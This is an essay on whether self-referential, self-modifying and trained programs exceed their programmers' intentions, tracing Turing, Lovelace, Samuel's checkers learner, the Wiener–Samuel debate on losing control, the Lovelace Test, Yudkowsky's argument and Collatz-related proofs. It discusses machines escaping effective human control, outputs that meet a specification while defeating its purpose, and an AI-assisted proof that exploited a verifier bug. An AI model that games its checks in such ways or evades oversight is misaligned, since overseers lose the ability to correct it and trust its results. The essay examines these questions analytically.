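# How programs that call themselves, rewrite themselves and invent their own symbols go beyond what their programmers intended

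## Programs, instructions, symbols and specifications

A computer program is a finite text of instructions that a machine, or another program, carries out. People write programs for a purpose, and most programs are plain tools. But a program can also call itself, hold a complete description of its own text, change its own instructions or another program's, and form internal symbols that nobody defined for it. Whether these abilities take software beyond its programmer's intentions depends on what "beyond" means. It could mean that the programmer did not foresee a behaviour, that the specification left it open, that nobody can explain it, or that nobody wanted it.

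### Instructions as numbers

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing divided the digital computer into three parts. The store holds information in numbered positions. The executive unit performs single operations, such as adding two numbers. The control ensures that the machine obeys its instructions in the right order. Turing modeled the computer on a human clerk who calculates on paper and follows a book of rules, and the store replaces both the paper and the book.

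In one of his examples, an instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302, and to put the result back into 4302, might appear in the machine as 6809430217. The first eight digits give the two positions, and the final 17 selects the operation. The instruction sits in the same store as the numbers it adds, and nothing in its digits marks it as an instruction. The machine performs the addition when the control reaches that position, but treats the same digits as a number a little under seven billion when another instruction uses them as a quantity. Adding 1 to that number would give 6809430218, which may select a different operation on the same two positions.

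Programmers call this treating code as data. A machine can do anything to a program that it can do to a number or a text, such as copy, search, translate or alter it. The earliest large electronic computers, the British Colossus (1944) and the American ENIAC (1945), could not do this. Copeland and Proudfoot recount in *Alan Turing* that people had to re-route cables by hand and set switches to prepare these machines for a new task. A machine cannot operate on a program that consists of cables.

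The control normally takes instructions in the order of their positions, but some instructions send it elsewhere, and some do so only on a condition. For example, if position 4505 contains 0, the control goes to the instruction in position 6707, and otherwise it continues in order. Conditional instructions let a machine repeat the same few instructions until the result of the test changes, so a very short program can run for a very long time.

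A program's input is what reaches it from outside. The state is everything about the machine at a given moment that affects what it will do next. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing defined this exactly for his theoretical machine as the "complete configuration", which consists of all the symbols on the tape, the square the machine is scanning and its internal condition. He gave a simpler example in 1950. A wheel with three positions clicks round once a second unless someone holds it with a lever, and a lamp lights at one of the positions. The state is the position of the wheel, and the input is the position of the lever. A table with six entries (three wheel positions, two lever settings) describes the machine completely. With the table, the starting position and a record of the lever settings, anyone can work out where the wheel will be at any later second. The computer then running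 at Manchester was the same general type of machine, but Turing put the number of its states at about 2 to the power 165,000. Nobody can write out a table of that size, but a program can serve the same purpose and be short enough for a person to write.

An interpreter is a program or machine that reads another program's text and carries it out. Turing pointed out that a digital computer with enough storage can mimic any discrete-state machine (one that moves in jumps between distinct states) once it has the right program, and he called such computers universal. In the paper that introduced the programming language Lisp, McCarthy (1960) wrote a universal function of this sort, called *apply*, in Lisp itself. It takes a list of arguments and an expression that describes a function, and computes the result, so one Lisp program can run any other.

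A program's text does nothing until something interprets it, and what it does depends on the interpreter. The expression `7 / 2` gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3.

### What a symbol is

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of artificial intelligence research, treated the computer above all as a machine for handling symbols. In *Computer Science as Empirical Enquiry* (1976), they defined symbols as physical patterns that can be components of larger structures called expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. The system can interpret an expression that designates a process if it can carry out that process. A symbol in a program is a reusable token that the program combines with other tokens and that usually stands for something.

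In the line `total = price + tax`, each of the three names is a symbol. For the interpreter, `price` stands for a place in memory, and the whole line is an instruction to change the state by adding the contents of two places and putting the sum in a third. For the programmer, `price` also stands for what a customer has to pay. If the programmer replaces `price` with `x7` throughout the program, every output stays the same, because the machine's behaviour depends on the token's role in the computation. The English word is there for people who read the code.

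A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training procedure sets. One of them might be 0.0371, in the 412th row and 88th column of a table. No programmer chose that value or decided what it should stand for, and taken alone it may stand for nothing. The network's neurons are units that each combine many weighted inputs into one output. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when researchers there examined individual neurons in language models, they found some that corresponded to recognisable words or concepts, but the vast majority mixed many unrelated ones.

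Several such numbers together can nevertheless do the job of a variable, even though nobody declared one. For OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), researchers trained small language models with most of the weights forced to zero, to make the remaining connections easier to trace. One test was to close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. A programmer would store the type in a variable, perhaps `quote_type`. In the trained network, the researchers found one internal channel that registers the presence of a quotation mark, another that separates single from double, and a later step that copies the type to the end of the text. This small circuit still worked when they removed the rest of the network, and the network failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. The models are far smaller than commercial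 ones, and OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of even these remain unexplained.

### Code, specification and intention

In ordinary talk, "what the program is supposed to do" can refer to three things. The intention is what the people who made or ordered the program wanted from it, whether or not they wrote it down. The specification is a written statement or test of what the program must do. The code is the text of the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* places these in a longer sequence that runs from intention through specification, algorithm, source code and machine code to physical execution, and illustrates the first two levels with a telephone app. The intention is to rid users of annoying calls from call centres. The specification might require the app to keep a list of call-centre numbers, update it at set intervals, and block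 any incoming call from a number on it. Code that meets this specification exactly will still let through calls from a call centre that has changed its number since the last update.

In this setting, a system is correct when it behaves as its specification requires, and it malfunctions when it does not. The theorist Raymond Turner, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, says that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over the program, so if the two disagree, the programmer must change the program. He grants that this is an idealisation. People sometimes revise specifications because what they asked for is impossible or too expensive, or because the text does not express what the clients wanted.

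What someone wants from a program, what they specify and what the program does can differ even in a task as simple as sorting. Someone who wants a program to sort lists of numbers, so that 3, 1, 3 becomes 1, 3, 3, might specify only that the output must be in ascending order, meaning that no item is greater than the item after it. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list satisfies this specification for every input, because an empty list has no neighbouring items to be in the wrong order. The program is useless, although it is correct in the narrow sense that it meets its specification.

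The course notes *Week 9* give the example of a program that always returns an empty list, which meets a specification requiring only that the output be sorted. They correct the specification by also requiring the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains exactly the input's items, each as many times as the input does. Excluding the empty list from the definition of "sorted" would not be enough, because a program that always returned the single number 7 would still meet the specification. It would also be wrong, because the empty list is the correct result of sorting an empty list. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on proving programs correct, begins its definition of "sorted" with the empty list.

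| Program | Output for 3, 1, 3 | Ascending order? | Exactly the input's items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the empty list | (empty) | yes | no |
| Sorts, but drops repeated items | 1, 3 | yes | no |
| Returns the input unchanged | 3, 1, 3 | no | yes |
| Insertion sort | 1, 3, 3 | yes | yes |

Both clauses are necessary. A program that returns its input unchanged satisfies the permutation clause, but its output may not be in order. (*Week 9* mistakenly gives the empty list as an output that would satisfy the permutation clause alone, but the empty list is a permutation only of itself.) Together, the clauses allow only one output for each list of numbers, since numbers can be put in ascending order in only one way.

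The specification still leaves much open. Insertion sort sets the first item aside, sorts the rest by the same method and then inserts the first item where it belongs. Another program could try every arrangement of the input until it found an ascending one. Both satisfy the two clauses, but twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and a machine that tried a billion each second would need about 77 years to go through them all. The person who asked for a sorting program presumably wanted an answer sooner but did not specify a time limit. The specification also leaves the order of equal items open. If the program sorts customer records by age, two customers aged 40 may come out in either order.

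*Week 9* includes a computer-checkable proof that insertion sort satisfies both clauses for every possible list. No such proof can connect the specification to the intention, since that would require access to the mental states of the people involved, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. *Insertion Sort* also states that a specification cannot be proved to be the right one, and quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." As a partial remedy, the chapter recommends stating the specification in two different ways and proving that they agree. For instance, one can define ascending order by comparing neighbours or by comparing any earlier item with any later one. This catches slips in wording, but it would not have caught the missing clause, because the empty list passes both versions.

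### Written and trained programs

The programs discussed so far follow instructions that a person wrote. For a trained program, people instead write a learning procedure and an objective, which is a score, and the procedure adjusts the program's parameters to improve that score. Amodei writes that an ordinary program does something because a human specifically programmed it in, whereas developers of generative AI choose the architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm, and the inner mechanisms emerge from these. This slightly overstates how much programmers control ordinary software, which is full of behaviour that nobody intended. But a programmer who finds a bug can usually point to the lines responsible, while a trained network may have no such lines.

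In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a small language model. Karpathy writes in *microgpt* that the file contains everything the algorithm needs and that larger systems add only efficiency. The model learns from about 32,000 personal names to produce new ones, and it has 4,192 parameters, according to Julio's walkthrough in *Demystifying AI*. Karpathy wrote the code, but the training process determined the final values of the parameters.

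Those values come about as follows. The parameters start out random. The program takes a name from the data and, at each letter, computes a probability for every letter that might come next. The objective, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the letter that actually follows: about 2.3 if the model gave it one chance in ten, about 0.7 if it gave it one in two. The program then calculates, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. In its simplest form the rule is

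θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

where θ is a parameter, L the loss, ∂L/∂θ the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter, and η a small number that sets the size of the step. Karpathy's file uses a refinement of this rule that adapts the step for each parameter. Then the program takes the next name. Nothing in the rule mentions vowels or syllables or the usual endings of names, and whatever the finished model has picked up about them lies in its parameters.

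The distinction between code, specification and intention still applies, though less neatly. The code now has two parts, the lines that Karpathy wrote and the numbers that training produced, and the written lines read the numbers much as an interpreter reads a program. The objective serves partly as a specification, although it gives a score where the sorting specification gave a yes or a no. The intention is for the model to invent plausible new names, but the loss measures how well it predicts the next letter of existing ones. A model that had memorised its whole training set would score extremely well and invent nothing. The objective does not penalise memorisation, although a network with 4,192 parameters is probably too small to memorise 32,000 names.

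## The claim that a program can do only what it is told

The claim that a computer cannot go beyond its instructions is about a century older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In the last note, Note G, she wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform", as Turing quotes her. She also set out, operation by operation, how the Engine would calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that are laborious to calculate by hand.

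A broader argument has grown out of Lovelace's remark:

1. The code and the input fix every step that a program takes.
2. The programmer wrote the code.
3. Whoever writes something intends what follows from it.
4. So the program does only what its programmer intended.

Lovelace claimed less than this. She wrote that the Analytical Engine could do whatever people know how to order it to do, and someone who orders it to calculate a Bernoulli number need not know what the number will be. The physicist Douglas Hartree pointed out in 1949 that her remark did not rule out future equipment that could "think for itself". Turing agreed, and added that the Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have mimicked a discrete-state machine that originates things, if one can exist. He thought her evidence gave her no reason to expect this of the Engine, but did not rule it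 out.

### Code, input and chance

The premise that code and input determine every step holds for an ordinary computer almost as well as for Turing's clicking wheel, except when the hardware fails. Turing calls such faults "errors of functioning" and sets them aside because they depart from the machine's design. He contrasts them with "errors of conclusion", in which a machine works perfectly but prints something false.

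Chance is another exception. Turing describes computers with an instruction that in effect throws a die and stores the result. An observer cannot normally tell such a machine from one that bases its choices on the digits of π, which are fixed. The premise still holds if the throws of the die count as input.

But "input" here includes much that the programmer does not control, such as the roll of a die, an opponent's moves in a game and, for a trained network, all of the training data. Code and input together can therefore determine everything a program does even when the programmer determines little of it.

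### Programs without a single author

Marvin Minsky, another founder of artificial intelligence research, disputed the assumption that a program has a single author. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas* (1967), he answered the claim that a program does only what its programmer told it to do by saying, "There isn't any one programmer." He predicted that several people at separate consoles would soon work on the same large program, each testing it on different examples and adding fixes independently. The program would improve, but none of them would understand all of it.

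One of Minsky's examples is a program by Warren Teitelman for a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two people. If cannibals outnumber missionaries on either bank, the missionaries there get eaten. Teitelman first wrote a basic search that preferred moves toward getting everyone across, and it got missionaries eaten. He then typed in advice telling the part of the program that measures progress to reject any position with missionaries on both banks and unequal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on the first. Minsky observes that someone can add such advice without knowing how that part works or where it is in the program. Earlier advice may even prevent the program from ever applying the new advice. He writes that a programmer who keeps adding partly understood patches "begins to hope instead of know".

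Changing "programmer" to "programmers" in the argument accounts for the authorship of every line, but a program can still do something that none of its programmers intended. If one person writes a rule that rejects certain moves and another writes a rule that sometimes bypasses it, the program will occasionally make a move that neither of them had in mind. Karpathy's trained model also has parameters that no programmer wrote, because training set them.

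### Consequences that nobody has in mind

The premise that people intend whatever follows from what they write is the weakest of the three. Turing answered a related claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise, by saying that machines often surprised him, mostly because he calculated too little or too hastily to decide what to expect. This reply is not very strong by itself. His example is a careless assumption that two voltages are equal, which is about the equipment rather than the program, and a critic could say that a more careful person would not have been surprised.

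Turing's better argument explains why people believe the claim. They assume that a mind that takes in a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. Turing thought this assumption was useful in many circumstances, but false. If it were true, anyone who knew the rules of arithmetic would already know every product of two twenty-digit numbers, and nobody would need a computer to calculate them. Programmers cannot have in mind everything that follows from their programs, so in that sense they cannot intend all of it.

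Minsky's essay includes a short program that does what it is told, but presumably not what anyone intended. The program finds the square root of a number X. It starts with a guess, R, of 1, and repeatedly replaces R with the average of R and X/R until the square of R is within 0.001 of X. For X = 2, the successive guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. But in the revised version of the essay, the last line of the listing prints V, the remaining difference between X and the square of R. A computer that followed the listing would print about −0.000006 instead of 1.4142.

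A defender of the claim could argue from a weaker premise, that programmers intend a general result and the particular steps inherit the intention because they serve that result. Minsky describes something similar. He thinks that people who believe a program must express an exact idea confuse form with content. A programming language demands exact spelling and punctuation, but this does not make the programmer's idea precise, just as a sonnet's fourteen lines do not make the poet's idea precise. Programmers would often accept any of a range of results. They can also write rules by which the program generates or chooses its own procedures. An acceptable result that a programmer never thought of would then still fall within the programmer's intention. A program that improves by practice is a good test of this premise.

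### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote such a program for checkers, or draughts. In 1955 he completed the first version that learned, and he demonstrated it on television the following year. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he estimated that exploring the whole game would involve perhaps 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, so no computer could play by working out every possibility. His program looks ahead at least three moves, and further when captures are pending, and scores each position it reaches. It then works backward to the current position, assuming that it will always choose the move with the highest score and that its opponent will choose the one with the lowest.

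Samuel called the formula for the score a polynomial, and it is essentially a weighted sum:

score = P + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

P measures the program's advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Each x measures another feature of the position, such as how many squares a side can move to or how many of its men stand in the centre. Each w is a weight that sets how much its feature counts and whether it counts for or against. Samuel supplied 38 features. The program used 16 at a time and held the other 22 in reserve. Most were simple, but some combined two others. At the start he gave all 16 the same weight.

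The program adjusts the weights by comparing its scores with what it finds later. It stores the score of a position, and at its next turn it looks ahead from the new position. If the look-ahead gives a better result than the stored score, the stored score was probably too low, and the features that counted in the program's favour deserve more weight. For each feature, the program keeps a running figure C for how often the sign of the feature's contribution agrees with the sign of the error:

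C ← C + (s − C)/N

Here s is +1 if the signs agree and −1 if they do not, and N grows from 16 to 256 as the feature stays in use, so later moves change C less. If C is 0.2 and N is 16, one agreement raises C to 0.25 and one disagreement lowers it to 0.125. The program then converts each C into a weight, which is a power of 2. In a list Samuel printed after 42 games, a feature with a C of 0.45 had a weight of 2¹⁸, or 262,144, while one with a C of 0.10 had a weight of 2⁴, or 16. If C becomes negative, the weight changes sign. A feature that repeatedly has the lowest C goes to the back of the reserve list, and another takes its place.

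For practice the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost three games, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to force it out of what was probably a dead end.

Samuel did not let the program adjust P, which he described as in effect one of the instructions that define the task. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and practice would have made it better at losing them. P also ruled out a useless formula. The learning procedure adjusts the scoring formula to make the present score agree with the score after looking ahead. A formula that merely counted the squares on the board would always achieve this, because the number of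 squares never changes, but it would be as useless as the sorting program that always returns the empty list.

The program played extremely poorly in its first seven games, but by the end of a 28-game series, people described it as a better-than-average player. During the series, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with the signs of their weights reversed. After 42 games of a later series, the feature with the largest weight was a combination of mobility and control of the centre. The program never learned to open a game in the conventional way, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner of the board.

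According to Samuel, a computer can learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who wrote its program at checkers. He does not describe a match against himself, so the evidence for this is thin, but the claim is plausible. In the thirty seconds or so it took over a move, the program could examine far more positions than a person can, and it weighed them with numbers that Samuel had not known how to choose. It was still unable to outplay checker masters in 1967, as Samuel reported that year in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, although Minsky wrote in the same year that it played at master level.

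### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Samuel's checkers program became evidence in a dispute over whether people can lose control of machines. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), rejected the view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can and do "transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He granted that the program considered only the features that people had given it, but he found originality in its tactics and even in how it weighted those features. Because the program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play (slightly longer than Samuel's own figure), Wiener concluded that it had escaped the programmer's "completely effective control".

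Wiener argued that a fast machine can finish its task before people understand what it is doing, and by then it is too late to prevent any harm. He accepted that they may be able, in principle, to understand any machine's behaviour eventually. The people in charge can have a working off switch and not know when to use it. Wiener compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have healthy muscles but cannot stand because their limbs send them no information about their position.

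Samuel replied in September 1960 in *Science*, which had published Wiener's article. In a passage reproduced in *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, on Today in Science History, he insisted that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. To believe otherwise, he wrote, is to believe in magic, or to believe that the human will is an illusion and that people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

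Samuel was right about where the program's behaviour came from. Every weight resulted from his rules and the games played, and Wiener never claimed otherwise. But the phrase "subsidiary intentions" stretches the word "intention". Samuel wanted a program that wins at checkers, and the final weights served that intention, but he did not intend those particular weights. He did not believe beforehand that a combination of mobility and central control should outweigh everything else, and he had given all the features equal weights because he did not know which ones mattered.

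Samuel reported a harder case from his own tests in 1959. During part of the second series, a programming error stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's formula. The computer was following exactly the rules that Samuel and his assistants had written. If everything that follows from a programmer's rules is a subsidiary intention, then so was this failure. Excluding it requires a further condition, most obviously that the result must serve what the programmer wanted. But with that condition, the claim that a program does only what its programmer intends is true only of programs that work as their programmers want.

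Turing had already challenged this type of argument by asking how anyone can be certain that their "original work" is not just the growth of a seed that teaching planted in them. If an idea derived from someone else's rules belongs to that person, then a pupil's discoveries belong to the teacher. Samuel could answer that pupils have a will of their own and machines do not, but his argument would then depend more on a view of free will than on any fact about programs.

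The two men never settled the matter. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Wiener returned to the checkers program in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), where he compared Samuel's position to that of God in the Book of Job and asked whether any creator can "play a significant game with his own creature". Long after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote that he had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had been largely unjustified. He was judging how computers had affected society up to 1981, which does not answer Wiener's point that people can understand a machine in principle and still understand it too late.

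### Four senses of "beyond the intention"

Wiener and Samuel disagreed partly because "beyond what the programmer intended" can mean at least four things:

- Behaviour is **unforeseen** if the programmer did not predict it.
- It is **unspecified** if the specification neither requires nor forbids it. (Behaviour that the specification forbids is simply incorrect.)
- It is **not understood** if the programmer cannot explain it even after seeing it.
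- It is **unwanted** if it conflicts with the intention.

Each of these can occur without the other three:

| Behaviour | Foreseen? | Specified? | Understood? | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program prints the 10,000th prime number, 104,729 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A sorting program keeps customers of the same age in their original order | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A small trained network closes a string with the right quotation mark | yes | yes | no | yes |
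| A call blocker rejects a call from a hospital | yes | yes | yes | no |

Few programmers know the 10,000th prime, but the specification determines it completely and anyone can check how the program found it. The programmer who wrote the sort knows what it does with equal items, although the specification does not mention them. After enough trials, OpenAI's researchers could have relied on their small network to close a string correctly before they traced the circuit that does it. In the last example, a hospital has taken over a call centre's old telephone number, but the number is still on the list, so the specification requires the app to block it. The programmer may have known that this would happen one day and can explain it fully, but the user still misses the hospital's call.

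Whether a behaviour counts as unforeseen also depends on how one describes it. Samuel foresaw that his program would improve, since he built it to do so, but he could not foresee which move it would make in the middle of its thirtieth game. His instructions deliberately left the weights open, and he did not foresee the ones the program settled on, but they were hardly unwanted, because they made it play better. The error that stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's formula was unforeseen and unwanted, but Samuel understood it well enough to report it. Wiener feared unwanted behaviour that people would not understand in time to stop. Samuel's reply establishes that such behaviour would have causes in the code and the input, but the behaviour could still be "beyond the intention" in all four senses.

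### The Lovelace Test

In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace Test of whether a machine can originate anything. They wanted a stricter standard than Turing's imitation game, in which a machine does well if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's. To pass the Lovelace Test, a program must produce some output, such as a story, by a process it can repeat, so that a hardware fluke does not count. Its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, must also be unable to explain how it produced the output.

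When the computer scientist Mark Riedl proposed a replacement for the test in 2014, he objected that no program could pass the original. Someone with the resources to build a program can also explain its output, given enough time. If the code and input determine every step, the designer can trace the steps one by one. This is also true of a program that learns, because the designer can examine the data it learned from.

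Samuel's program shows how much patience this takes. He reported that evaluating one position with 16 features took 7.5 milliseconds, so the program could evaluate at most 4,000 positions in the thirty seconds it usually had for a move. A person who needed a minute to check each evaluation would take almost three days, without sleep, to check one move. In ten hours of play, the program could make at most 4.8 million evaluations, which would take the same person about nine years to check. Even for a program of the 1950s, then, the designer could explain everything largely in theory only. Wiener had made a similar point about understanding that comes too late.

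A time limit could fix the test, but programs would then pass for the wrong reasons. A payroll program that thirty people have patched over twenty years might produce a figure that nobody can explain within a week, but nobody would call the figure creative. An unchanged program might also pass one year and fail the next because someone had invented a better tracing tool.

Whether a program passes the test also depends on what counts as an explanation. A complete list of arithmetical steps shows that an output had to occur, but not necessarily why the program made this move rather than another, or what it would do in a slightly different position. If an explanation has to show these things, the designers of large neural networks often cannot give one, and their programs may well pass. Turing expected such cases. He wanted his definition of a machine to include one that works even though its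 builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they used a largely experimental method. On this reading, the test detects behaviour that people do not understand, which is worth knowing about a program, but originality is only one of many possible reasons for their failure to understand it.

### No ghost in the machine

A program can go beyond its programmer's intentions without anything inside it deciding whether to obey. In *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008, republished on Read the Sequences), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, discusses a common reaction to the idea of building a benevolent AI, that a program able to change its own code would simply remove any constraints on it. He argues that there is only the program, so any decision to change the code must itself result from the original code and the input it takes in. In his view, people who expect the program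 to reject its constraints are imagining a little ghost in the machine that reads the instructions and decides whether it likes them.

He illustrates the same mistake with a beginner's program that works out the cost of some apples and carrots. The student had put the lines that print the totals before the lines that calculate them, so the program always printed zeros. When a tutor pointed this out, the student objected that the right solution was logical and that the computer should reorder the instructions. The student neither foresaw nor wanted the zeros, but anyone who reads the lines in order can see why they appear. Today a student could give the program to a language model, which could probably put the lines in the right order. But the language model is a second program with its own trained parameters, and the correction would come from it rather than from the computer that ran the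 first program.

Yudkowsky accepts that a program can act in ways its programmers did not choose in advance. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, made better moves than its makers could have programmed explicitly, though those moves still resulted from a chain of causes that began with their code. Because there is no ghost in the program, it will not rebel for no reason, but it also will not notice that an instruction is foolish unless something in its code or training enables it to.

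Some readers replied that this argument ignores machine learning. They said that developers now start a program that learns from its circumstances, rather than designing a finished AI, and that the result may have goals nobody gave it. They compared this with evolution, which favoured people who reproduced but also led to many people who have no interest in having children.

The reply does not refute Yudkowsky's claim about causes. He explicitly allows for what a program takes in through its senses, as long as the original instructions provide for it, and a training procedure is an instruction of this type. He also writes that the programmer's instruction is the only ghost there "at least at boot time", which leaves room for later change. But the reply weakens the reassurance someone might take from his argument. A programmer who writes a decision rule by hand can read it before running the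 program, while a developer who trains a program can read only the training procedure, and the resulting rule may differ from what the developer wanted without any visible sign. This can happen without the machine rejecting any instruction, because nobody wrote the rule that the trained program follows.

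## Recursion, self-reference and the limits of prediction

Even when a person has written every line of a program, reading the lines does not always reveal what it will do. Some of the shortest programs that show this use recursion, which is a procedure's use of itself in its own definition. A simple case of recursion is the factorial of a whole number n, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n:

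```
factorial(0) = 1
factorial(n) = n × factorial(n − 1)     if n is greater than 0
```

To compute factorial(4), an interpreter needs factorial(3), so it puts the multiplication by 4 on hold and starts again from the top with 3 in place of 4. It does the same with 2, 1 and 0. The first line gives factorial(0) directly, and the interpreter then works back through the multiplications on hold:

```
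factorial(4) = 4 × factorial(3)
             = 4 × 3 × factorial(2)
             = 4 × 3 × 2 × factorial(1)
             = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 × factorial(0)
             = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 × 1
             = 24
```

The interpreter keeps a record, called a frame, of each unfinished call's value of n and the point at which to resume. When the interpreter reaches factorial(0), five frames are open, each with a different n, although the function has only one definition. It is easy to prove that the process ends, because n is a whole number and each call lowers it by 1, so it must reach 0.

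### The Collatz rule

By some accounts, the German mathematician Lothar Collatz proposed in the 1930s a rule for which nobody has found such a proof. If n is even, halve it. If n is odd, replace it with 3n + 1. Stop at 1. A recursive function can count the steps:

```
steps(1) = 0
steps(n) = 1 + steps(n / 2)        if n is even
steps(n) = 1 + steps(3n + 1)       if n is odd and greater than 1
```

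Starting from 5, the numbers are 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, so steps(5) is 5. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, and starting from 28 takes 18. Starting from 27 takes 111 steps and reaches a maximum of 9,232, according to MIT Technology Review's *Are computers ready to solve this notoriously unwieldy math problem?* (2021).

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1. If it is false, some starting number leads either to a cycle that does not contain 1 or to ever larger numbers, and the function never returns for it. The proof for the factorial does not work here, because n sometimes rises.

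Most people who have studied the problem think the conjecture is true, partly because of a rough calculation. Tripling an odd number and adding 1 always gives an even number. About half of these even numbers can be halved only once, a quarter exactly twice, an eighth three times, and so on. That makes two halvings on average, so each odd number in a sequence should typically be about three quarters of the odd number before it. But the calculation treats the halvings as if they were coin tosses, and nobody has proved that they behave that way in every sequence. It also would not rule out a second cycle.

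The other reason is that computers have found no exception. By 2021 they had checked every starting number up to nearly 300 billion billion, and David Barina has since extended the search to 2⁷¹, about 2.4 thousand billion billion. Barina still treats the conjecture as unproven. In *3n + 3^k Problem*, Barina and Maat (2026) prove that a family of related rules always ends in a known cycle if the Collatz conjecture holds.

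In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It was written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a small program called the kernel then checks. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel, according to Lean's own account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug. In September 2026, Lech Mazur released a manuscript with a more modest result through ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on open mathematical problems. The manuscript claims that some fixed share of all starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 × ln(n) steps. (The number 27 is not among them, since it takes more than the roughly 34 steps this limit would allow.) ProofAtlas lists the review of this result as unfinished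 and the full conjecture as open.

A small change can make such a rule hard to predict. *The Recursion Theorem*, a chapter of online notes on computability, misprints the rule for odd numbers as 3n instead of 3n + 1. The misprinted rule is easy to understand completely, because three times an odd number is odd. Once the sequence reaches an odd number above 1, it triples forever, so the function returns an answer only for 1, 2, 4, 8 and the other powers of 2. With the "+ 1" restored, nobody has been able to work out which numbers it returns an answer for.

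The programmer who writes the three lines of the steps function can understand each line and carry out any single step on paper. But if the specification requires an answer for every positive whole number, the programmer does not know whether the program is correct. Its behaviour is unforeseen only because nobody has been able to work out all the consequences of those three lines. The program uses no random input or training data, and no second programmer contributed to it.

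### A program that prints its own text

Recursion differs from self-reference, in which a program has access to a complete description of its own text. The factorial function calls itself by name, and the interpreter looks up the definition. The function never has its own text as data, so it could not compute, for example, how many characters its definition contains.

Some languages have a command that prints a program's own text. In GWBasic, the one-line program `10 List` prints its own listing. *Self Aware Programs*, an online tutorial, calls this something like cheating and looks for a program that prints itself using only ordinary text operations. A program consisting of the command "print" and some text in quotation marks cannot do this, because the command and the quotation marks always make it longer than the text it prints. Adding them to the quoted text makes the program longer again.

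The solution is to use the same text twice, once as instructions and once as data. It works even in English:

> Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

Anyone who obeys the first sentence writes down exactly these two sentences. In Python, the same idea takes two lines:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
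print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template. The second line inserts the template into itself and prints the result. In the template, `%r` marks where Python inserts a text in quotation marks, `\n` starts a new line, and `%%` produces a single percent sign. The output is the same two lines, character for character. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the logician Willard Van Orman Quine. This one uses no recursion, since the interpreter runs each line once and stops.

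The mathematician John von Neumann used the same method in his design for a machine that builds a copy of itself. The machine uses its description once as instructions and once as data to copy into the new machine. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats his machine and the quine as consequences of a single theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

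Kleene's second recursion theorem generalises the quine from printing to any computation at all:

**For every computable function g(x, y), there is a program e whose output on any input y is g(e, y).**

Here x and y are texts, and "computable" means that some program calculates g. If the calculation of g(e, y) never ends, e also runs forever on the input y. A programmer who wants a program to use its own text can write an ordinary program with two inputs and assume that the first will be the program's own text. The theorem guarantees a program with one input that behaves as if this were true. If g(x, y) is x, then e is a quine. In another example, from *Self Aware Programs*, the program prints its own text backwards if that text is longer than the input, and otherwise prints the collected works of Shakespeare.

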